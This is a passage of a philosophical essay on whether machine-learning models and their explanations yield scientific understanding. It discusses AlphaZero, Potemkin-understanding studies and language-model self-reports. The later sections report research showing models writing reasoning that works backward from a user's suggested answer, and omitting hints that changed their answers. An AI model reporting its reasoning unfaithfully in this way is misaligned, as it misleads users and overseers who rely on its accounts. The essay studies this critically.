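In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that wherever researchers can collect X-rays, sick patients lie differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on signs of disease and one that relies on posture then make identical predictions about every available patient, so they get the same test results. If posture and disease weren't connected at another hospital, we would be back in the first case. A single patient who was sick but lay as healthy people do would distinguish the models, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create the equivalent, either by adding signs of disease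 to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or by finding a ward where everyone has to lie in the same position. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how the hospital takes X-rays.

In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon about every possible input and relies on no accidental feature. Oh and Jin describe it abstractly, but a water tank can illustrate it. A tap runs at 3 litres a minute for 5 minutes, so an empty tank ends up with 15 litres. One network keeps a running total and adds 3 litres for each minute, much as the tap does. Another uses the trick with squares that the loan network might have used:

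> [(3 + 5)² − (3 − 5)²] / 4 = (64 − 4) / 4 = 15

Both networks are right for every flow rate and every length of time. A faithful explanation of the second would describe it adding the flow rate to the number of minutes and squaring the result, but nothing in the tank corresponds to that sum. A scientist who took this explanation as an account of the tank would be wrong, even though her model was reliable and the explanation was faithful to it.

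A scientist who happened to have the first network would reach a true conclusion about the tank. Oh and Jin say that she still wouldn't know it was true, because the other network would have given her equally good test results. She was lucky to get the first one. Their argument is convincing about knowledge, but it may not settle whether she understands. Some philosophers, including Kvanvig, have argued that understanding is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. If they are right, she might understand how the tank fills without being able to know that she does.

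A designer could try to remove the luck by building the network so that it can only keep a running total. Oh and Jin agree that a faithful explanation of such a network could correctly describe the tank. But the explanation would repeat an assumption the designer built in before training. That assumption would also cover only the main steps. The network might still carry out each addition in a way that resembles nothing in the tank, and if the designer fixed every detail by hand, there would be nothing left to discover.

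The tank also suggests a limit to the argument. Both networks correctly imply that there would have been 18 litres if the tap had run for another minute. On Woodward's account, this information is explanatory however the network computed it. So if a scientist knows that a model stays accurate when people intervene on its inputs, she can use it to explain an outcome without learning anything about the mechanism. Oh and Jin can answer that she must learn this from interventions on real tanks, since a model might fit records of past cases and still fail when someone adjusts the tap. They would be right about where the evidence comes from, but their conclusion would still be more secure for claims about mechanisms than for claims about how the outcome depends on the inputs.

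### What outside evidence has to supply

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't say why the process works. Juan Durán has applied this idea to machine learning. A reliabilist might object that if a model tracks the phenomenon well enough, researchers don't also need evidence that it shares the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin accept this reasoning for predictions. A doctor can reasonably believe a reliable network's diagnosis without knowing how the network reached it. They deny that the reasoning extends to beliefs about mechanisms, because the process has proved reliable at predicting outcomes but not at revealing what produces them.

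A more ambitious reliabilist reply is that the whole procedure of training a model, explaining it and attributing the result to the world may be reliable. If such claims had usually proved correct in some field, a researcher might be justified in believing the next one without checking it. But someone would first have had to check the earlier claims against independent knowledge of how those phenomena work. The justification would therefore still depend on outside evidence, though that evidence would concern the method's record instead of the particular disease.

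In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models that can be useful in science without resembling what they represent. Oh and Jin think this supports their argument, because if a useful model need not resemble its target, its usefulness can't show that it does.

Oh and Jin distinguish two claims a researcher might make on the basis of the chain. On what they call the strong reading, she claims to have found how the phenomenon actually works. This would require independent theory about the mechanism, evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. They leave open how much of this would be enough. On the weak reading, she claims only to have found a possible structure worth investigating. Even then, they say, the feature must fit with existing theory, agree with evidence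 from better-known systems, or be open to testing.

The last of these requirements, that a hypothesis be testable, is very easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't make a hypothesis worth testing. A hospital could test whether moving the left-right marker on an X-ray gives the patient Covid-19, but nobody would, because everyone knows what the marker is for. Researchers rely mostly on prior knowledge to choose which hypotheses to test.

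Oh and Jin also allow that, with this kind of support, the chain can provide some objectual understanding, because a researcher learns which features go together and with what probability. This depends on a generous definition of objectual understanding. Dellsén's definition requires a person to grasp what the phenomenon depends on, and someone who knows only that a certain posture goes with a certain diagnosis doesn't grasp that.

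Explanations are more useful in practice than the abstract argument may suggest. The two models in the posture case make the same predictions, so testing their predictions couldn't tell them apart, but faithful explanations of them would differ. A radiologist who saw that one model relied on the angle of the patient's shoulders would immediately be suspicious. Her knowledge that posture is irrelevant to the disease doesn't come from the explanation, but without the explanation she would have had no reason to think about posture.

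### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess is a good place to study whether people can learn something new about a subject from a model of it, because much of the evidence from outside the model is available from the start. The rules are completely known, and anyone can investigate a suggested move by playing on from it.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in it that human players lacked. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. From a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and some worse lines. They treated a concept as a list of numbers, v, that gives a weight to each activation in one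 layer of the network. For plans that increase something, such as the activity of a player's pieces, v had to satisfy:

> v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight in v and adding up the results. So v picks out something that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers chose the v with the smallest total weight, which keeps most weights at zero and so leaves out irrelevant activations.

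To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, they then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether this version improved on new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

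Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

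| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant. Their reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If scores changed by whole puzzles, eight rises and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

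The researchers gave the grandmasters no verbal explanations, but if the grandmasters understood individual moves, they did so through explanations they worked out from the examples. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a square where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen and stand better. Without that advance, White would be losing. Anyone who plays through the line can see why the detour matters, much as Lipton's viewer can see from an orrery why Mars seems to go backwards. Grandmasters can also put such reasons into words. One said that a queen move in another puzzle stopped a knight, protected a pawn and would be useful if White later advanced a different pawn.

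The concepts are a better candidate for understanding without explanation. Schut and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and that their descriptions of the concept may be incomplete. If the grandmasters still learned to recognise it, they would be like Kuhn's physicists, who see that a new problem is similar to an old one without having a rule that defines the similarity.

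The scores don't show that this happened. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player might look harder for surprising moves, and would then do better on any set of AlphaZero's puzzles. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves. They found that the weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from positions that shared a concept than from randomly chosen ones, but they didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters. A future study could teach a grandmaster one concept and test her on another, and include similar-looking positions where the usual plan fails. If she improved only on the concept she had studied, and rejected the plan where it didn't work, that would be good evidence that she had grasped what the examples had in common. The existing results are better evidence that the grandmasters learned to choose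 AlphaZero's moves more often.

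## Whether an explainer must understand what it explains

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero although the program explained nothing to them. Language models, by contrast, will explain almost any subject, but people disagree about whether they understand any of it. The question seldom comes up with human explainers. If a teacher explains the tides clearly, her pupils assume that she understands them and that this is why they can learn from her. Perhaps a person could explain something without understanding it, but explaining it well might still be good evidence of understanding.

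### Whether telling passes on understanding

Wei separates knowing from understanding with the example of a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows the cause, but cannot explain how wiring could start a fire. In essays on Plato and Augustine from the 1980s, the historian of ancient philosophy Myles Burnyeat concluded from similar contrasts that telling people something can pass on knowledge but not understanding.

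Burnyeat and other scholars argued that *epistēmē*, the Greek word translators usually render as "knowledge", is often closer to "understanding". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason is that knowledge can come in isolated pieces. Someone can learn that it is raining by looking, without any idea of what causes rain. Burnyeat remarked that it would be merely sad if E = mc² were the only part of modern physics a person knew, but nonsense to say it was the only part she understood. If understanding means seeing how things connect, a listener still has to see the connections for herself after a speaker has stated them.

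Kenneth Boyd replied in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that some understanding is easy to get from testimony. For example, when a policeman tells a driver that the road is closed because a tree has fallen across it, she understands immediately because she already knows how a fallen tree affects traffic. In a 2020 essay, Stephen Grimm denied that understanding and knowledge differ sharply in this respect. He argued that both are sometimes easy to pass on and sometimes hard. A layman who hears a mathematician state a theorem may not even come to know that it is true, because he cannot tell what it means.

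Boyd and Grimm seem right that telling can be enough for understanding. But Burnyeat was right that the listener must contribute something too. The driver understands from the policeman's sentence only because of what she already knows, just as an electrician would understand the fire from the sentence that didn't help the child. If the listener has to make the connections herself, the explainer may not need to have made them.

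### Teachers who lack what they teach

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey holds that the teacher doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but that the children come to know it.

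This teacher is a poor example of someone who cannot follow her own explanation, because she may know evolutionary theory very well and answer every question the children ask. In Strevens's terms she understands *with* the theory, as a historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston. If understanding where humans came from requires believing the explanation, she helps her pupils gain an understanding she lacks. She lacks it because she does not believe the explanation, though she grasps how it works.

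A better example is a supply teacher who reads out an absent colleague's lesson on the tides without understanding it. A bright pupil still works out from the lesson why most coasts have two high tides a day. He then asks why the tides are bigger at new moon. The notes don't cover this, so she cannot answer.

The supply teacher has conveyed a good explanation without understanding it, as did the guest who read from the foreign cookbook. A defender of the fourth dependence could reply that she only delivered the explanation of the colleague who wrote the notes, and that he understood the tides. On this view somebody must understand the explanation, but not necessarily the speaker. This reply is harder to apply to language models. They learn from text that people wrote, many of whom understood their subjects, but they can produce an explanation that no person has given before. If such an explanation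 is correct and a reader learns from it, it would be odd to deny that it was an explanation merely because nobody had understood it beforehand.

The supply teacher can recite one explanation without being able to notice what a pupil has missed, choose an example to suit him, or tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. She would need these abilities to keep explaining when he asked a second question. It is hard to see how she could deal with a whole class's questions without them, and they are much of what philosophers such as Hills mean by understanding.

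### Understanding without being able to explain

Zagzebski claims that understanding includes being able to explain. This fits her wider view that understanding is transparent, meaning that a person who understands something is aware that she does. If a person is aware of how the parts of a subject fit together, it seems she should be able to say something about how they fit. Grimm denies that understanding has to include the ability to explain.

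The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the epistemologist John Greco, distinguishes the object of understanding, which is what a person understands, from its vehicle, which is whatever represents the object to her. With a good map of Manhattan, the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. For Lipton's viewer, the vehicle is an orrery, so she may be unable to put what she understands into words. Zagzebski's example of the American Civil War is more persuasive than an example about bread dough would be, partly because so much of what there is to understand about a war comes to us in words.

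Explaining also takes skills that have little to do with the subject, such as patience and a sense of what the audience knows. An engineer who loses his audience may still understand a bridge better than anyone else in the room. Failing to explain something is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't understand it. A good explanation is better evidence of understanding, at least in people, and examiners rely on this when they ask a candidate to define a term.

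### Models that define a concept and misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether examiners can rely on the same evidence with language models. They first argue that short tests work for people because, in practice, people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

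To state this precisely, let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of strings on which no human misinterpretation agrees with f\* throughout, so a person who gets them all right must have the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend, if:

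> f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

Such a model passes a test that would be conclusive for a human, and still has the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to apply the same concepts by classifying examples, producing examples that met set conditions, and editing texts to fit or not fit a concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't. The rates below cover only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

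| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest and highest model | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Producing | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the results and halves all three rates to correct for it. But the researchers doubled only the classification rate, so the post makes the models look better at the other two tasks than they were.

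The post's other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition can't be the conclusive test of human understanding that a keystone is supposed to be. Newman's daughter, for example, could repeat why planes fly without understanding it. The study also has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no human who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly then misapply it. Some of the material was also hard to judge. Experts in behavioural science had to say which biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a careful reader might disagree with them.

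Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that passing them made models only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

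The formal definition has a similar problem, because a single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line has not misunderstood what a haiku is, so errors must be more than occasional slips to show a misunderstanding. The rates in the table are too high for most of the models' failures to be occasional slips, but they don't show how many came from misunderstanding the concept and how many from something else, such as difficulty counting syllables.

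A further test asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2 per cent. In a more general test, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded answers that it had written to be right or slightly wrong. On average, the grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. o3-mini did no better than average on this second test, which the LessWrong post calls puzzling. Part of the reason may be that writing a slightly wrong answer and then spotting the error is harder than recognising one's own example.

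### A similar test on newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 puzzles from a collection called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver normally has to apply the rule to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from a second grid to a possible first.

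The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of the drop comes from requiring a pass on every task, since a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. On 50 new puzzles the team made, no model passed everything more than 8 per cent of the time. Again, there is no human baseline for the five tasks. The team only checked that at least one colleague other than a puzzle's author could solve it in the normal way.

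In one respect these results reverse the earlier ones. In the Potemkin study, models could state a concept and often failed to use it. Here, writing the program was among the hardest tasks, so models often produced the right grid for a puzzle whose rule they could not write down. They resemble the orrery viewer more than the student who recites. (The comparison is not quite fair, because Beger and colleagues checked each program on hundreds of grids and a worked-back grid only once.)

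Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer agreed with its own program only about 21 per cent of the time on the 400 public puzzles. This low agreement rules out the possibility that the model was faithfully applying a slightly mistaken rule. Otherwise it is not very surprising, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. Each task also took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, whereas a person who had written it down would still remember it.

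Simple unreliability may account for much of the rest. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. The researchers retested it on 20 puzzles it had passed. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 per cent of trials with a single task repeated five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, which gave erratic results, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. So most of these failures would have appeared without comparing different uses of the rule.

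A language model's correct definition of a concept is therefore weaker evidence that it can use the concept than a person's would be. It doesn't follow that the model understands nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, though not with human, experiential understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends asking which mechanism performs a given task, since the mechanisms in one model may range from crude statistical associations to something much closer to understanding. A model could then repeat a definition from memory and use an unrelated mechanism to write the poem. That would produce the pattern Mancoridis and colleagues found, and "Does the model understand rhyme schemes?" would be a poor question.

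### Passing understanding to a human expert

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, proposed judging a machine by what it can teach. They give two conditions and regard each as sufficient for scientific understanding:

- The system can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation, which is de Regt's criterion, and can use them in a new context.
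- The system can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

They turn the second into a test. A human or machine teacher explains a scientific theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations "in various contexts", the teacher understands the theory.

The second condition is too easy to meet if transferring understanding just means causing it, since a textbook does that. Krenn and colleagues evidently mean more. They describe a program that solved an open problem in quantum physics and presented the core of its solution clearly enough for physicists to understand it and use it elsewhere. Yet they deny that this showed that the program understood, because it had not explained the discovery in terms of quantum theory.

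The test is better than the condition, because the referee also questions the teacher. But it relies on a comparison, and two poor explainers can be hard to tell apart. If the supply teacher's pupil learned the lesson on tides by heart, teacher and pupil would recite it equally well. The referee could expose them only by asking about something the lesson left out.

Whether the Potemkin study undermines the test depends on what the referee asks for. In Krenn and colleagues' wording, the referee compares explanations. GPT-4o's explanation of the rhyme scheme was fine, so a referee who asked for nothing else would have passed it. If the referee also asks the teacher to apply the theory to unfamiliar problems, the study is more an argument for the test than against it, because it shows why an ordinary exam is not enough. He would still be generalizing from a limited number of questions, and Mancoridis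 and colleagues argue that this is safe only when we know roughly how the examinee is likely to go wrong. A referee who can choose his next question after hearing the last answer can judge better than one with a fixed list. Krenn and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear.

They also set aside whether the teacher's explanation is true, so a machine that taught phlogiston theory brilliantly could pass.

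More recent benchmarks now score explanations separately from predictions. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific thinking, found that GPT-5.5 had a much smaller prediction error than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.002 against 0.01), but their explanations scored about the same (0.59 and 0.61). Both did far better on each measure than the next tier of models. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20b had a lower average error than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its explanations scored half as high. Ranking these models by prediction error alone would therefore put some of them in the wrong order as explainers.

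### Models that explain themselves

In the examples so far, models explain tides and rhyme schemes. When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, the model has to explain its own computation. This raises the question of how faithfully its self-report describes what it did.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared how a model did a sum with how it explained doing it. They traced the activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes. One estimated the approximate total, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate is near 92, for example, a last digit of 5 makes the answer 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

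That reply is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. A child could learn addition from it, and the model may well understand the method. It fails only as an explanation of what the model had just done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but had to find its own way of adding because nothing in the text showed how. If so, the model learned to describe addition separately from learning to do it, and its description would match its own method only by luck.

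In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asked for help with a sum involving the cosine of a large number and mentioned that he had got 4. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4, but the tracing showed that it had started from the user's answer and chosen an intermediate value that would lead there. The written steps did shape the output here, but the reader would have mistaken them for an independent check.

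To see how often such things happen beyond these single cases, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. These low rates show that reasoning that looks complete can leave out what changed the answer, but they don't show that the rest of the reasoning was false.

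A model's written reasoning can also include the right consideration without its answer reflecting it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot definitions that researchers had subtly falsified. In some cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the flaw but dismissed it, and the model accepted the definition. A user who read only the reasoning might have expected the model to reject it. Both reasoning models also accepted 78 false definitions that at least one model without such reasoning rejected. One of these definitions omitted where a failure had to occur before a standby component would take over.

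### Training models to report on themselves

Researchers can check a model's self-report more easily if they have trained the reported fact into the model themselves. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between things such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for features like quiet or natural light. The models could then report with some accuracy how heavily they weighed each feature, although they had never been told the weights. Further training to report the weights correctly made them more accurate, even about kinds of choices that this training had not covered.

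This is encouraging, but weights of this sort describe what a model's choices depend on, not how it computes them. As with the loan network, different calculations could lead to the same choices. The report about carrying the 1 was wrong about how the model computed its answer.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey tried to test models' access to their internal states more directly. He identified the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations in the middle of an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when none had been added. So the reports carried information about the model's internal state, but a user who relied on them would miss most of the added concepts.

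Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer an account of why models can report some things and not others. They measure how each internal activation affects what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations the J-space, and argue that the model also uses them for deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They compare the J-space to the small part of human brain activity that, according to one theory, becomes available for speech and planning. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who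 work on that theory, locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers.

If Gurnee and colleagues are right, self-reports should be more reliable about what is in the J-space than about what lies outside it. That would explain the addition example if the two routes lay outside the J-space and the schoolbook method lay inside, though the 2025 study could not have tested this. But a representation that is ready for use in words need not lead to a true report. The researchers identify such representations by their effect on what the model writes, and the idea of carrying the 1 did affect the model's reply. The reply would be a faithful explanation only if it also described what had produced the total.

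### How people misreport their reasons

People can give mistaken explanations of their own choices, and conclusions about machines should take this into account. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that when they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was best, shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric, and when asked, virtually all denied that position had mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most did not notice the swap, and many explained their choice by features of the face they had rejected.

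Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases apply a general theory about why anyone would choose such a thing, rather than observing what influenced their own choice. Anthropic's suggestion about the sum is very similar. In both cases the explainer understands stockings or addition well enough to say something sensible, which makes the account easy to believe. So a false self-report alone doesn't show that models lack an ability that people have. However, a person who adds 36 and 59 on paper can correctly report that she carried the 1, because she went through the steps she describes. A model that writes out its working before it answers is closer to her position, although Chen and colleagues' results show that the working may still leave something out.

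People's misreports are also easier to allow for than an AI system's. We have all been customers, so we can guess that a shopper might favour whatever she handled last, but we have no experience of estimating a total one way and working out its last digit another way.

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons in a way that they can't check a shopper's. Nisbett and Wilson could not ask the same woman to choose again without remembering her first choice, so they had to compare her with other shoppers. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, and the model wrote that it had refused an applicant because of her income, the bank could raise the income on the form, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again, many times if the answers varied. If the model kept refusing the loan, the bank would know that the stated reason was false, without having to settle whether the model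 understood what it wrote.

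## Whether a machine's output can be understood as a text or an action

When a bank changes an applicant's income and reruns its language model, it treats the model's stated reason as a hypothesis about a mechanism. Most people who use language models instead read the output as they would a letter, or watch a system work on a task and say what it is trying to do. Hermeneutics describes both activities, but its writers had human texts and actions in mind, and some of their ideas depend more than others on a person having produced the words.

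### Reading a story that nobody lived

Suppose a language model writes a short story about a widow who still sets the table for two every evening, and a reader says she understands it. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) summarizes Dilthey's view as follows: people's experience becomes public in texts, artworks and institutions, and an interpreter understands these by re-experiencing the life they express. Unless the model has experiences of its own, which a moving story doesn't show, the story expresses no grief of its author's, and the reader has no life to re-experience. The model learned from the writing of widows and novelists who did have such experiences, but the story doesn't express the experience of any one of them.

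Dilthey also thought that interpreters rely on a shared background of language and custom, which he called objective spirit. The reader can understand what the second plate means because she comes from a culture in which couples eat together, and much of the model's training text came from such cultures. But for Dilthey this background matters because it leads an interpreter to somebody's experience, which it doesn't do here.

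Ricoeur's theory more easily allows for machine-written texts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that readers interpret the meaning of the text, not the author's intention, and that they explore a world "in front of" the text, one they can imagine living in. They begin by guessing what kind of text it is, and may confirm or revise that guess as they read on. The reader can do all of this with the model's story. She thinks it is about grief until she learns, near the end, that the widow has told nobody her husband is dead. Then she sees that the second plate is there to deceive the neighbours.

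However, Ricoeur also defined discourse as someone saying something about something to someone. By this definition, even a written text that has become independent of its speaker once had one. Razeghi reports that Maciag treats every meaningful text as autonomous, whatever its origin, but concedes that artificial text changes or even excludes the context readers usually rely on. Maciag's position goes further than Ricoeur's. One could extend Ricoeur's view more cautiously by looking for the "someone" among the people who use the text. An editor who prints the story in a magazine offers it to readers, although he didn't choose the words. It is less clear whether output that nobody has adopted counts as discourse in Ricoeur's sense.

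### What makes an output mean something

All this assumes that the model's words mean something. According to Razeghi, the philosopher Luciano Floridi denies this and holds that the outputs are syntax without semantics until a human reader gives them a meaning. Cappelen and Dever (2021) take the opposite view in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what *makes* it mean that.

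The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Nothing in the diagram obviously relates to credit. The training history is more helpful. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor, and adjusted it until its outputs came close to those scores. With other training data, the same program could have ended up assessing people's political affiliation.

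Cappelen and Dever are externalists, meaning they think factors outside a system help determine what its states are about. Externalism began as a theory of human language. Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because of how other speakers used it. Saul Kripke argued similarly that a name refers to a person through a chain of uses going back to the original naming. Cappelen and Dever think these theories rely too heavily on features specific to humans, so they look for a more abstract version that also covers machines. On their account, the causal history of SmartCredit's outputs makes them about credit risk.

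This is a good answer to Floridi. If Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one, a model's lack of inner understanding doesn't show that its output is about nothing. The same reasoning seems to apply to the word "widow" in the story, which the model learned from people who used it to refer to widows.

But a causal history can leave the content unsettled. Suppose the old assessors gave low scores to applicants from one district who repaid their loans, and SmartCredit does the same. Its scores are wrong if a low score means that the applicant is a bad risk, but right if it means that an assessor would have given her a low score. The bank's use of the score supports the first reading, and the training data support the second. Lucie's third question is which considerations led to her own 550, and a theory of what the number means doesn't answer it. Having content also doesn't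 make something a text to interpret. A fuel gauge has content fixed by outside factors, but nobody reads a gauge as they would a letter. Externalism supports the more modest claim that an output can be about the world and can be true or false.

### Outputs as candidate readings

Razeghi, a computer scientist, sets aside the question of whether models understand. He reserves the word "understanding" for people who belong to a history and a tradition and can answer for what they say. He calls what a model does artificial interpretation, and he treats its outputs as candidate readings, proposals that someone still has to judge. He describes the exchange as a loop:

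1. A person writes a prompt, which reflects her situation and assumptions.
2. The model generates a reply, within limits set by its training, its instructions and any documents it retrieves.
3. The person appropriates the reply, which means that she checks it, revises it and puts it to use. This may change what she asks next.

Suppose a lease says that the tenant may not keep animals, and a tenant asks a language model whether she can have a goldfish. It replies that the lease forbids all animals. The reply may be correct, but if she takes it as the settled meaning of the lease, she makes the mistake that Razeghi calls interpretive misplacement. She doesn't know which law or which clauses the reply relies on, or whether another reading is defensible. He proposes six criteria for judging the whole exchange, which in her case would come to this:

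- **Part–whole integrity.** The reading fits the clause about animals and also the rest of the lease.
- **Ambiguity sensitivity.** The reply points out that "animals" may or may not include fish.
- **Plurality.** It gives a second reading if one is defensible, for example that the clause covers only animals that could damage the flat, since a later clause makes tenants pay for scratched doors.
- **Evidence discipline.** Each claim cites a passage or carries a label saying that it goes beyond the text.
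- **Procedural reflexivity.** Before the tenant sees the final version, a separate step looks for faults in the draft that someone could check, and repairs them.
- **User appropriation.** The tenant can challenge the reading, change it and use it in her own reasoning.

Razeghi's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. Some of his criteria are measurable, but they mostly assess the procedure. For instance, he suggests checking the logs for substantive changes by users, but the tenant could replace a sound reading with a bad one. A better test would give two groups the same leases and plant misreadings in some of the replies they receive. One group would use an ordinary chatbot, and the other would use Razeghi's procedure. If the second group caught more of the misreadings without rejecting more sound readings, that would be evidence that the procedure works. We have some reason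 to expect it to help, since Xuan and colleagues' chatbot improved people's judgement by warning them what they could not learn from an explanation.

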